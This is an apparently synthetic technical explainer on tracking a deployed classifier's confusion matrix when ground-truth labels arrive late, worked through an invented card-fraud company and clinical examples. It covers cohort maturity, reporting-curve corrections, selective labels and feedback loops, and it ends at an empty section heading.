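# Monitoring Deployed Classifiers with Live Confusion Matrices When Labels Arrive Late

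## What a live confusion matrix shows

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, and card payments into suspected fraud or not. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the classifier's decisions by predicted class and true class, showing how often it was right and which classes it mistook for which. Developers usually fill in this table once, before release, using test cases whose true classes they already know. With a live confusion matrix, software keeps updating the table after release. It compares predictions with the true classes as these arrive, recounts the table for each hour, day or week, and displays it on a dashboard.

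A live confusion matrix is worth the trouble because a failing classifier rarely stops running. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, gives the example of a translation service. If the service returns nothing, a timeout or an error message reveals the fault. If it returns a wrong translation, the software reports no error, and users often can't tell that the translation is wrong. Similarly, a fraud classifier that has begun to miss fraud still answers every request on time.

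### The four cells and what people compute from them

Take an invented payment company whose classifier screens 100,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. The classifier gives each payment a score between 0 and 1 and marks it as suspected fraud if the score reaches a threshold. A payment that it marks is an alert. An ordinary day looks like this:

| | Alert | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
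| Fraudulent | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 990 (false positives) | 98,010 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

"Positive" here means only "belonging to the class someone is looking for". Some authors put the true classes in the columns instead of the rows, so it is worth checking the headings first. With more than two classes, the table has a row and a column for each.

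Five measures come from these counts. TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the four cells.

| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of the frauds does the classifier catch? | TP / (TP + FN) | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | What share of the alerts are really fraud? | TP / (TP + FP) | 800 / 1,790 = 44.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of legitimate payments set off an alert? | FP / (FP + TN) | 990 / 99,000 = 1% |
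| Accuracy | What share of all decisions are right? | (TP + TN) / all | 98,810 / 100,000 = 98.81% |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall taken together? | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,600 / 2,790 = 57.3% |

There are 99 legitimate payments for every fraud, so even a 1% false positive rate produces more false alerts than true ones, and more than half of the investigators' work is on innocent customers.

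Accuracy is probably the most familiar of the five, and for rare classes it is close to useless. A classifier that never alerts gets all 99,000 legitimate payments right and all 1,000 frauds wrong, which makes 99%. It beats the real classifier and catches nothing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, build the same trap with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100, at the price of 495 false positives, has an accuracy of 94.9%, against 99.0% for a rule that always answers "negative". The reason is that accuracy is an average of two rates, weighted by how common each class is:

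accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 1%. The payment company's accuracy is therefore 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9881, in which recall has a weight of only 0.01. If recall fell by half, from 80% to 40%, another 400 frauds a day would get through, but accuracy would fall only from 98.81% to 98.41%, a change few people would notice on a chart.

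F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out the true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues raised the true negatives from 0 to 10,000 and held the other three cells fixed, F1 stayed at 0.900. But F1 depends on which class counts as positive. With "legitimate" as the positive class, the payment company's four counts give an F1 of 99.4% instead of 57.3%. F1 can also stay the same when the classifier changes. If the company caught only 700 frauds a day but raised only 741 false alerts, F1 would still be 57.3%, even though recall would fall ten points and precision would rise about four. A dashboard that shows a single score should show the four counts next to it.

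### From one table to a series of tables

A test set yields one confusion matrix, but monitoring needs one for each period, and how the software divides the periods affects what a viewer can see. Huyen distinguishes sliding statistics, which restart in each time window, from cumulative statistics, which keep adding to earlier totals. Suppose the payment company's recall is 80% for 29 days and drops to 40% on the thirtieth. A daily chart shows the 40%, but a cumulative chart shows 78.7% (23,600 of 30,000 frauds caught), which looks like a minor fluctuation.

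Short windows reveal a change sooner, but they also raise more false alarms. The company sees about 42 frauds an hour, few enough for hourly recall to fluctuate by chance. A Sunday may also differ from the Friday before it because of ordinary weekly patterns. An hour with no alerts has no precision, because the formula divides zero by zero. The code of Baygin and colleagues returns "not a number" in such cases. On a chart the equivalent is a gap, which is better than a zero because a zero would suggest that every alert was false.

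Huyen notes that some monitoring platforms merge hourly statistics into daily ones. This works for a confusion matrix as long as the software stores counts and computes the rates last. If a classifier catches 800 of 1,000 frauds on a normal day and 20 of 100 on a holiday, the average of the two daily recalls is 50%, but recall over both days is 820 out of 1,100, or 74.5%.

### The path from a prediction to an alarm

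Behind the dashboard, each payment goes through six steps.

1. The classifier scores the payment and writes a log record: the payment's identifier, the time, the score, the threshold in force, the decision and the version of the model.
2. A label arrives from somewhere else, for instance a notice that the cardholder has disputed the payment. The label, or ground truth, is the answer that the company takes as true.
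3. A join matches the label to the log record through the identifier.
4. A counting job assigns the matched pair to one of the four cells and adds up the cells for each window.
5. The dashboard charts the counts and the rates.
6. An alarm goes to a member of staff if a rate leaves its expected range. (An alarm is about the classifier as a whole. An alert is about one payment.)

Suppose a payment on 3 March scores 0.41 against a threshold of 0.70 and passes. On 9 April the cardholder disputes it. The counting job then adds one false negative to the table for 3 March, five weeks after the mistake. Until then, the payment is either missing from the table or wrongly counted as a true negative, depending on how the company treats unlabeled payments.

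The log needs to include the threshold because the same model produces very different tables at different thresholds. On a test set of 2,000 cases, Baygin and colleagues got a recall of 78% and a precision of 70% with a threshold of 0.568. Lowering the threshold to 0.280 raised recall to 95% and reduced precision to 35.3%, using the same scores. If an engineer lowers the threshold and the log doesn't record it, the next table looks like it came from a different classifier. With the logged scores, the team can later calculate the table for any other threshold. The log also needs the model's version number because old and new models often run side by side during a rollout, and a table without versions combines their results.

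### What is available at once and what has to wait

Only the first of these steps happens in real time. The company has the score and the decision seconds after a payment, and by midnight it has the column totals for the day's table, 1,790 alerts and 98,210 passes, which give an alert rate of 1.79%. It doesn't yet know how many decisions in each column were right or wrong. Recall, precision, the false positive rate, accuracy, F1 and prevalence all depend on that split. Engineering can't make these figures available immediately, because they depend on outcomes that nobody has reported yet.

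The alert rate is a weak substitute for a confusion matrix. If the classifier catches 400 frauds in a day instead of 800, while false alerts rise from 990 to 1,390, the total is still 1,790 alerts. The real-time chart stays flat even though recall and precision have both halved, to 40% and 22.3%.

The wait for labels depends on the task. Google Maps, one of Huyen's examples, can check its predicted arrival time as soon as the trip ends. For card fraud, Huyen gives a typical dispute window of one to three months, after which a company can presume that an undisputed payment was legitimate. A fraud classifier's dashboard may therefore refresh every minute while its newest complete confusion matrix still covers last quarter.

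### Three ways in which the data can shift

When the labels are in and the table has changed, the classifier itself may be exactly the program it was before. Often the payments have changed. Write X for the inputs (amount, country, merchant, hour) and Y for the label. The joint distribution of the two splits up in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

Huyen defines three kinds of shift according to which factor moves and which stays put.

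Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. In August, the company's customers travel, so a larger share of payments comes from abroad. A foreign payment of a given kind is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in July. If the classifier performs worse on foreign payments, its overall recall or false positive rate gets worse, even though it scores each payment the same way as before.

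Label shift is a change in P(Y), or prevalence, while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a breach at a retailer puts more stolen card numbers on the market, and frauds double to 2,000 in 100,000 payments, each looking much like the frauds of the month before. Recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 1%. The day's table now has 1,600 true positives and 980 false positives, so precision rises from 44.7% to 62.0%, while accuracy falls from 98.81% to 98.62%, even though the classifier has not changed. Larger changes in prevalence can have a much larger effect on precision. At a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, Baygin and colleagues calculate a precision of 88.9% when half of all cases are positive and 0.8% when one in a thousand is. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore the measures to trust under pure label shift, although the other two kinds of shift can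 change them as well.

Concept shift, which Huyen calls concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X): the same input now has a different chance of being positive. For example, fraudsters may learn that small grocery purchases attract no attention and switch to them. A 20-euro supermarket payment used to be almost certainly genuine and is now less likely to be, but the classifier still scores it by the old pattern. If it now misses half of the frauds it used to catch, the table shows 400 true positives and 600 false negatives. Recall is 40%, and precision drops to 28.8% because the false alerts remain. The fraudsters caused this shift on purpose, so it is also an attack, though attacks can take other forms.

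These types of shift are harder to separate in practice. Foreign payments are riskier on average, so more of them also means more fraud. Huyen treats such cases as both covariate shift and label shift, but that is generally not right under the strict definition of label shift, which requires P(X | Y) to stay the same. Here P(X | Y) changes because a larger share of the frauds now comes from abroad. Several shifts can also happen together, and a fault in the company's own software can look like any of them.

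### Legal duties to monitor

In the European Union, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't prescribe a confusion matrix or any other measure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept that duty's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define "high-risk" and the requirements that providers must check their data against. Both now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so it is unclear until then how far the duty reaches in practice. It probably wouldn't apply to the payment company anyway, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

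## Matching predictions with labels that arrive late

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. The payment that passed on 3 March and drew a dispute on 9 April had a label delay of 37 days. How the company treats payments during the wait matters because 98,210 pass every day, and almost all go weeks without a label.

### The join step by step

Payments that have a prediction but no label yet wait in a queue. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, give each entry in such a queue four parts: the inputs, the prediction made on arrival, the arrival time and the time at which the label will come. They can fill in the label time because they simulate the delay. A real company can't, so it stores a cut-off date instead. The join then runs like this:

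1. When the classifier decides, the software copies the log record into the queue and adds a cut-off date, say 120 days later.
2. When a label comes in, the software finds the payment by its identifier and adds it to the table for the day of the prediction.
3. If the label changes later, it moves the payment to another cell.
4. On the cut-off date, it treats any payment that still has no label as legitimate.
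5. If a dispute comes in after the cut-off, it reopens the case and corrects the old table.

Step 2 works only if both records carry the same identifier. Amazon's monitoring service can generate the identifier automatically or use one that the customer supplies, in which case the customer must make sure it matches (AWS manual page, *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions*). Banks may well report disputes under their own reference numbers, in which case a payment company needs a table that translates them into its own identifiers. If the translation fails for half of the disputes, 100 missed frauds a day drop out of the count and recall appears to rise from 80% to 88.9%. It is therefore worth charting the number of unmatched labels separately.

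Labels also change, for instance when a cardholder recognises a purchase after disputing it. Arize, a monitoring vendor, lets the newer label overwrite the older one. That gives the right final table, but the company running the classifier should also keep the older label and both dates. Otherwise it can't reconstruct how the table for 3 March looked on 4 March, which some of the comparisons below require.

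Nobody reports a legitimate payment, so without the cut-off the true negatives would stay in the queue forever. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe the same rule in a system modelled on their industrial partner's. They mention a month as an example and use 7 and 15 days in their experiments. By default, Arize matches labels with predictions for only 14 days, though its support team can extend the period. With a 14-day limit, the dispute of 9 April would arrive too late to be counted in the table for 3 March.

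### Scoring the decision that took effect

The classifier may change before a payment's label arrives. Suppose that by 1 April the company has retrained its model on other frauds by the same gang, and the new model would score the 3 March payment 0.86 instead of 0.41. If the counting job uses the new score, it will count the disputed payment as a true positive, although the payment went through. The confusion matrix therefore has to use the decision logged when the payment was made.

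Some data stream researchers deliberately rescore cases while waiting for their labels, which is called continuous re-evaluation. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes the aim as finding out whether, and how fast, a model corrects a wrong first prediction before the label arrives. Its example is a scanner that repeatedly classifies a newly released app as malware or harmless, where a late correction is still useful because an app store can remove the app. For fraud detection and online credit scoring, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) considers repeated predictions infeasible and concentrates on the first one.

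Awad and Sengar ran 15 classifiers on 12 data streams and compared the predictions made on arrival with new ones made 100 labels later. The later predictions made up for the damage done by the delay when a stream was actively drifting, but brought no gain on stable streams. A dashboard that scored the later predictions would therefore overstate performance most when the data are drifting.

A second prediction for the same payment can still be a real decision. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) built a model that classifies a payment again after the card has been used for further payments, so that investigators can block the card sooner. Such a model needs its own log records and its own confusion matrix.

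### How long labels take

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues distinguish two ways labels reach a card-fraud system. Investigators call cardholders about the riskiest alerts and enter the answers, which gives recent labels but few of them (100 cards a day in the paper's experiments). All other payments stay unlabeled until a cardholder notices a fraud and disputes it, and administrative procedures can add further delay. The two routes overlap a little because investigators usually check all recent payments on a compromised card, so one alert can also expose frauds that the classifier missed.

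Nguyen and colleagues measured how long it took in a real system to block a card after its first fraud. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that fraud labels often arrive much later, one to six months after the prediction. They call this wait a "blind period" and try to make up for it with PRODEM, a second model that predicts the fraud model's errors.

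The most detailed recent figures come from the payment company Ant International. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's payments from April and May 2026 and counted fraud reports from banks together with fraud chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute). Of the labels that arrived by 26 October, five to seven months after the payments, 65.5% arrived within 30 days, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 98.3% within 120. Later reports were not counted, so the true percentages are somewhat lower. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that payment systems commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model, which fits these figures.

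The ten-day and six-month figures differ partly because the studies measure the delay to different events. Nguyen and colleagues measure the time until someone blocks the card, and they include cards that investigators caught through an alert. Han and colleagues measure the time until a recorded report or chargeback. A dashboard needs a different figure, the share of *missed* frauds that someone has reported after a given number of days, which a company has to measure from its own records.

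### Why a young table looks too good

A cohort is all predictions made in one period, followed together until their labels have arrived. It is mature when nearly all of them are in. Suppose the payment company's investigators review every alert on the same day, and cardholders report 30% of the missed frauds within one day. (The 30% matches the figure for blocked cards, but that one includes cards caught through alerts, so the real share for missed frauds is probably lower.)

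One day after the payments, the company knows about all 800 frauds it caught and 60 of the 200 it missed. Recall reads 800 / 860, or 93.0%, when it is really 80%. The other measures depend on what the software does with the 98,150 passed payments that nobody has reported:

| Measure | Day 1, unreported payments counted as legitimate | Day 1, unreported payments left out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
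| Recall | 93.0% | 93.0% | 80.0% |
| Precision | 44.7% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 98.95% | 43.2% | 98.81% |

Leaving out unreported payments empties the true-negative cell, which makes the false positive rate meaningless. Arize scores only predictions that have labels, so a company that sends it only investigators' findings and fraud reports would get the figures in the middle column. Counting unreported payments as legitimate works well for every measure here except recall, the one most people watch.

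According to Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, the labelled cases give a correct but outdated picture if neither the classifier's decision nor the true class affects which labels arrive and when. Otherwise the picture is biased. In fraud detection, both affect the labels, because alerts get their labels sooner than passed payments do, and cardholders report frauds but not legitimate purchases.

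Precision is accurate on the first day because every alert already has its label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend tracking a form of precision, the share of fraudulent cards among those that investigators check. If 40 of 100 checked cards are fraudulent, the company knows immediately that the share is 40%. If there were only 50 fraudulent cards that day, the best possible share was 50%, so the system achieved 80% of what it could. The company can't calculate that 80% until it knows how many cards were fraudulent in total, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reserve this measure for tests on past data.

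When alerts have to wait for review, the precision estimate can also be biased, but downwards. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a real case in which the count of confirmed fraudsters levelled off while the detector kept flagging users. Many of those users were banned in subsequent fraud cases. Counting them as false positives in the meantime would have made precision look lower than it was.

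Now let the classifier get worse, so that true recall falls to 60%. It catches 600 frauds and misses 400, of which cardholders report 120 within a day. The one-day figure is 600 / 720, or 83.3%. Beside the mature baseline of 80%, that looks healthy, even slightly improved. Beside earlier one-day figures of 93%, it is a drop of almost ten points. The fair comparison is between cohorts of the same age. In general, if *r* is true recall and *F* is the share of missed frauds already reported, then

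recall shown = r / (r + (1 − r) × F)

With Ant International's percentages for the later ages, the company would see this:

| Age of cohort | Missed frauds reported (F) | Recall shown if true recall is 80% | Recall shown if true recall is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30% | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| 30 days | 65.5% | 85.9% | 69.6% |
| 60 days | 85.7% | 82.4% | 63.6% |
| 90 days | 93.9% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
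| 120 days | 98.3% | 80.3% | 60.4% |

A comparison at one day shows the direction of the change but only about half its size. By 30 days, most of the 20-point change is visible.

Han and colleagues tested their new fraud model against two older ones on randomly assigned payments from small merchants. When they counted chargebacks, the payments were only 11 to 83 days old, so many chargebacks were still to come. They compared the models on payments from the same 66 dates, so the payments' ages matched and each model was missing about the same share of labels. The new model's chargeback rate was 28% below that of the system it replaced. None of the rates was final, but the gap is believable as long as disputes arrive equally fast for all three models.

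Monitoring software may not automatically match predictions with labels that arrive late. In Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*, the default window ends when the monitor runs, so a weekly run on 31 January covers predictions from 24 to 31 January. Users can set an offset to move the window back. Lengthening the window is a poor substitute for moving it. Prati and de Faria calculate that, with a constant delay, a window ending now has to grow by the full delay to keep the same chance of containing a labelled case of a rare class. At the payment company, 458 payments are enough for a 99% chance of at least one fraud. If every label took 30 days, the window would need 3,000,458 payments, of which only 458 would have labels.

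### Grouping by prediction date or by label date

The tables so far group predictions by the day they were made. This keeps each mistake with the classifier that made it, but the figures for past days keep changing as labels arrive. Recall for 3 March is 93.0% when calculated on 4 March and 80.3% when calculated on 1 July. On a chart of daily recall, the newest days look best, so a stable classifier seems to be improving. The company can address this by hiding cohorts below a certain age or drawing a separate line for each age.

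Alternatively, the company can count each case on the day its label arrives. Each day's table is then final by midnight, which is convenient for reports. When the amount of fraud is steady, the table also gives the correct recall, since 800 newly caught frauds and 200 newly reported misses make 80%. But the caught frauds are from today and the misses are from the past few months, so the recall is wrong when the amount of fraud changes. Suppose frauds double to 2,000 a day while the classifier's true recall stays at 80% throughout. On the first day, the table has 1,600 caught frauds and still only 200 reported misses, which gives 88.9%. If fraud stays at that level until reports reach 400 a day and then drops back to 1,000 a day, the table has 800 caught frauds and 400 misses, which gives 66.7%. The one-day figure by prediction date stays at 93.0% the whole time.

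A replacement model has the same problem, because its first weeks of tables include the old model's misses. Label dates are still useful for planning investigators' work and for noticing when a bank has sent three weeks of disputes at once. Amazon's service files incoming labels by collection date, which does no harm if the counting job then uses the prediction date.

### Correcting recall with a reporting curve

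If the company knows what share of missed frauds cardholders normally report within a day, it can estimate the rest. It takes mature cohorts and divides the misses reported by day 1 by the misses reported by day 120. Repeating this for each age gives a reporting curve. The correction is then

estimated misses = reported misses / F

On the bad day, dividing 120 reports by 0.30 gives 400 misses, so estimated recall is 600 / 1,000, or 60%. The company has the right answer after one day instead of four months. Prati and de Faria suggest displaying the share of a measure's denominator that comes from actual labels. Here that share is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.

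The correction fails if the share of misses reported within a day changes. Say a bank's dispute system has a backlog, and only 15% of the missed frauds are reported within a day instead of the usual 30%. The company sees 60 reports, divides by 0.30 as usual and gets 200 misses. It estimates recall as 600 / 800, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. The uncorrected one-day figure is 90.9%, close to the usual 93%. Since 60 is also the number of reports on an ordinary day, the company will probably conclude that there was less fraud to catch. The error can also go the other way. If a new app makes disputing easier and 45% of misses are reported within a day, a healthy classifier with 80% recall appears to have 72.7%.

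The first day's counts can look the same whether there is a reporting backlog or the day was quiet. The company can ask the bank which it was or, more slowly, check the cohort's later counts. An estimate of 200 misses implies about 131 reports by day 30. If there was a backlog and it has cleared by then, the company will have received about 262 reports, which would show that its first estimate was too low.

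It is hard to tell from the published figures how much reporting curves change in practice. At Ant International, 67.2% of April's labels and 64.1% of May's arrived within 30 days. If the payment company used April's percentage on a cohort that behaved like May's, it would estimate a recall of 61.1% instead of 60%, which is a tolerable error. But two neighbouring months are little evidence, and the share that arrives within one day probably varies more, because a single late delivery from a bank affects it more. Very early corrections are also noisy. If only 1% of misses have been reported, 400 missed frauds produce about four reports, and one report more or fewer changes the estimated number of misses by 100.

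### Stopping the clock at a fixed window

A label is censored if it would arrive after the company has stopped waiting for it. Suppose the payment company sets its cut-off at 30 days and ignores later disputes. Its tables settle at 131 misses instead of 200, and recall settles at 85.9% instead of 80%. Recall measured this way can still show a trend if reporting stays stable, but another company with the same classifier and a 120-day cut-off would report 80.3%.

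Censoring also damages the reporting curve. In records that end at 30 days, every known fraud report came within 30 days, so the curve reaches 100% there and the correction adds nothing. The company needs to keep accepting late disputes for at least some cohorts to find out what its cut-off leaves out. (Some frauds nobody ever reports, and no waiting period recovers those.)

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, develops a theory of learning from delayed and censored labels. The theory is about training classifiers, so it applies to dashboards only by analogy, but its central idea that a missing label is itself information carries over well. Of the payments that pass, 200 in 98,210 are fraudulent, or 0.20%. If a payment has not been reported after a day, the chance that it is fraudulent falls to 140 in 98,150, or 0.14%, and after 120 days it is about 3 in 100,000. Summing the one-day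 probability over all 98,150 unreported payments gives the 140 frauds still to be reported, the same result as the reporting-curve correction.

Gaikwad measures how much a company learns by waiting for a window of length W. In the simplest case, where every input has the same chance of getting its label in time, the formula is

coverage = q + (1 − q) × I₀ / H

Here *q* is the share of cases whose label arrives within the window, *H* is the uncertainty about the label given the inputs, and *I₀* is how much of that uncertainty a missing label removes. If the delay does not depend on the true class, a missing label removes none and coverage equals *q*. If every fraud report arrives within the window, a payment with no report by then is legitimate, so coverage is 100%. *I₀* can also be negative. When a laboratory returns clear negatives quickly but retests suspicious samples, a missing result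 leaves a doctor less certain.

Gaikwad also tested the two simple treatments of missing labels in a simulation with 6,400 training examples, choosing delays so that about 45% of the positives and 97% of the negatives had labels when the window closed. Classifiers trained by discarding the unlabelled cases, or by treating them as negative, levelled off at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best achievable. Two methods that allowed for the delay brought this excess close to zero. One weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of having a label by then, the same correction as dividing 120 by 0.30. The other replaces missing labels with probabilities, and was given the true delay distribution. The simulation is therefore no evidence that these methods would cope with an unexpected backlog.

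Data from the company Criteo give an idea of how quickly a missing label becomes informative. In about 16 million advertising clicks, where a purchase could follow up to 30 days later, a 12-hour window provided about 45% of the information about who would buy, and the full 30 days provided 98%.

Waiting longer also has a drawback. In another simulation, early labels were often wrong and improved with time, but the total collection period was fixed, so a longer wait left fewer usable cases. The excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero with a moderate wait, then rose again with longer waits. The trade-off is similar for a dashboard, except that a longer cut-off makes the results less current instead of reducing the number of cases.

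## Labels that never arrive or are changed by the decision

Some labels never arrive, however long the company waits. Nobody may check the case, or the classifier's own decision may stop it before it has an outcome. Other labels arrive on time but describe an outcome that the decision changed. Each situation damages a different part of the confusion matrix:

| Situation | Example | Damage to the table | Still measurable |
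|---|---|---|---|
| Only alerts get labels | Investigators check suspicious payments, and nobody reports the rest | No split between false negatives and true negatives | Precision |
| An alert stops the case | A bank refuses a loan | No split between true positives and false positives | Share of passed cases that are positive |
| An alert changes the outcome | A hospital treats a patient before the predicted event happens | Some true positives look like false positives | Usually the share of passed cases that are positive |

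### When only alerts get labels

If cardholders stopped reporting the frauds the classifier missed, the payment company could still calculate the classifier's precision but not its recall, because it wouldn't know how many of the 98,210 passed payments were fraudulent. Software that treats every unreported payment as legitimate would show no misses and a recall of 100%.

A milder form of this probably affects every company that relies on reports. If cardholders never notice 50 of the 200 missed frauds, measured recall settles at 800 / 950, or 84.2%, instead of the true 80%, and the reporting curve can't correct the error. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, unreported frauds also enter the training data as genuine payments, so the next model may learn to pass similar frauds.

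Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases receive them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from laboratory testing, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

### When an alert stops the case

Suppose the company's software refuses every suspicious payment automatically. A refused payment can't lead to a dispute, and although some honest customers will complain, others will use a different card. The company then knows that 200 of its passed payments were fraudulent and 98,010 were not, but it has no labels for the 1,790 refusals. The number of true positives could be anywhere from 0 to 1,790, so precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and recall anywhere from 0% to 89.9% (1,790 out of 1,990).

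D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from a consulting job for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved an applicant the AI model would have refused, but not when the officer had refused someone the model would have approved, because there was no loan to repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions have this effect too, since a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether that defendant would have missed the trial.

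Missing labels make it hard to test a more lenient classifier on past data. If a new fraud classifier would pass 300 payments that the old one refused, those 300 could all be frauds or all be honest purchases. D'Amour shows that the uncertainty in comparing the two classifiers grows in proportion to the share of cases that only the new one would pass.

Running both classifiers at once works better. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compared people deciding with and without AI advice. If cases are randomly assigned to the two systems, the difference in their false positives can be measured even though neither total can. The same arithmetic works for two classifiers that each get a million randomly assigned payments. Suppose the old one passes 980,100 legitimate payments and 2,000 frauds, and the new one passes 984,100 and 2,500. Both groups contain roughly the same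 numbers of legitimate payments and frauds, so the new classifier must have refused about 4,000 fewer legitimate payments and stopped about 500 fewer frauds. The company can decide whether that is a good trade without knowing the precision of either classifier.

Stopped cases can also make a good model look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained three models to flag laboratory tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them. When a doctor skips a test on a model's advice, the hospital loses the label for a case the model was sure about, and the difficult cases remain. The researchers simulated this with Stanford hospital records and measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). AUROC on the remaining tests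 was up to 20% below its true value, so a hospital that relied on it might have switched off a working model.

The confusion matrix omits payments that another part of the system refuses. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe fixed rules that deny obviously suspicious payments before they reach the classifier. If a classifier catches 800 of 1,000 frauds, its recall is 80%. If a new rule then denies 400 of those 800, the classifier catches 400 of the remaining 600 and its recall falls to 66.7%, although the company stops as much fraud as before.

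### When the decision changes the outcome

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff see the alert and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The confusion matrix then records a false positive.

Suppose such a model raises alerts for 200 patients, 100 of whom would have the predicted event without extra treatment. Its true precision is 50%. The treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 40 of these events, so the hospital records only 60, and measured precision falls to 30%. If treatment had prevented all 100 events, the best result for the patients, measured precision would have been zero. Preventing 40 events also lowers measured recall. If another 25 patients have the event without an alert, true recall is 80% (100 out of 125), but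 measured recall is 70.6% (60 out of 85).

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated the effect with a published model that uses electronic health records. The simulation varied how often an alert led to extra treatment and how often the treatment worked. At the highest settings, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's scores did not change. A value that far below 0.5 means that patients with high scores had fewer events than patients with low scores.

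They also derive a correction, which amounts to adding the prevented events back:

true precision = measured precision + prevented events / alerts

In the example, that is 30% + 40 / 200 = 50%. The hospital can't count events that didn't happen, so it has to estimate them from the number of additional patients treated and the effect of the treatment. If the alerts led to 160 additional treatments, each lowering the risk of the event by 25 percentage points, they prevented 40 events. If the hospital wrongly believes that the effect is 30 points, it adds back 48 events and gets a precision of 54%. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. Real hospitals also have to assume that they have recorded everything that influences both who gets treatment and who gets worse, and they can't test that assumption.

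Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that evaluating a model on all patients gives biased results because treatment changed some outcomes, and so does using only untreated patients, because staff chose whom to treat. A trial that assigns treatment at random avoids both problems because its untreated group is representative. In a trial with 1,518 discharged patients, some of whom got follow-up calls, the researchers compared two models that predict readmission. They needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model was better if they used only the untreated group, but about 200 if they used a method that also reweights the treated patients.

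Alarms based on uncorrected figures are unreliable and can come too early or too late. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated 12 kinds of deterioration in a readmission model. A monitor that ignored treatment raised an alarm fastest when the whole population changed, partly because measured precision had already dropped when the model went live. In other settings it was among the slowest. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), warns that too much trust in a model can also delay detection.

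Researchers disagree on whether the passed cases remain a safe measure because they are measuring different things. Ansari and colleagues ask how these patients do under the care they would have had anyway. They find that the share without an event is unaffected, provided the model influences treatment only through its alerts. Feng and colleagues ask how *all* of these patients would do under one particular treatment, such as no follow-up appointment. They find that the share looks too good, because doctors tend to choose that option for healthier patients.

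Hospitals could count bad outcomes instead of using a confusion matrix, but comparing the counts before and after alerts are introduced can't isolate the effect of the alerts. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* reports that deaths, resuscitations and unexpected transfers to intensive care fell from 6.06% to 5.51% of hospital stays after one hospital introduced an automatic warning score. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found only one study with a statistically significant fall in deaths, and in that study deaths also fell among patients without alerts. Staff training or extra attention may have caused both declines.

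A harmful model's precision can instead rise after deployment. Suppose a model predicts death for 200 patients, of whom 100 would die with full treatment. If doctors treat some of them less because of the prediction, and 40 more die as a result, precision rises from 50% to 70%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models can do harm while their measured performance stays good, and concludes that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign of benefit.

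At the payment company, investigators ask about payments that have already happened, so their questions don't affect whether a payment was fraudulent. A warning shown before a transfer can change the outcome, because if the customer reads "this may be a scam" and cancels, there is no fraud to record. To test whether predictions affect outcomes, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions to cases at random while collecting labels, before any model is trained, and comparing the outcomes. This is acceptable only where a random prediction does no harm.

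### Missing at random and missing not at random

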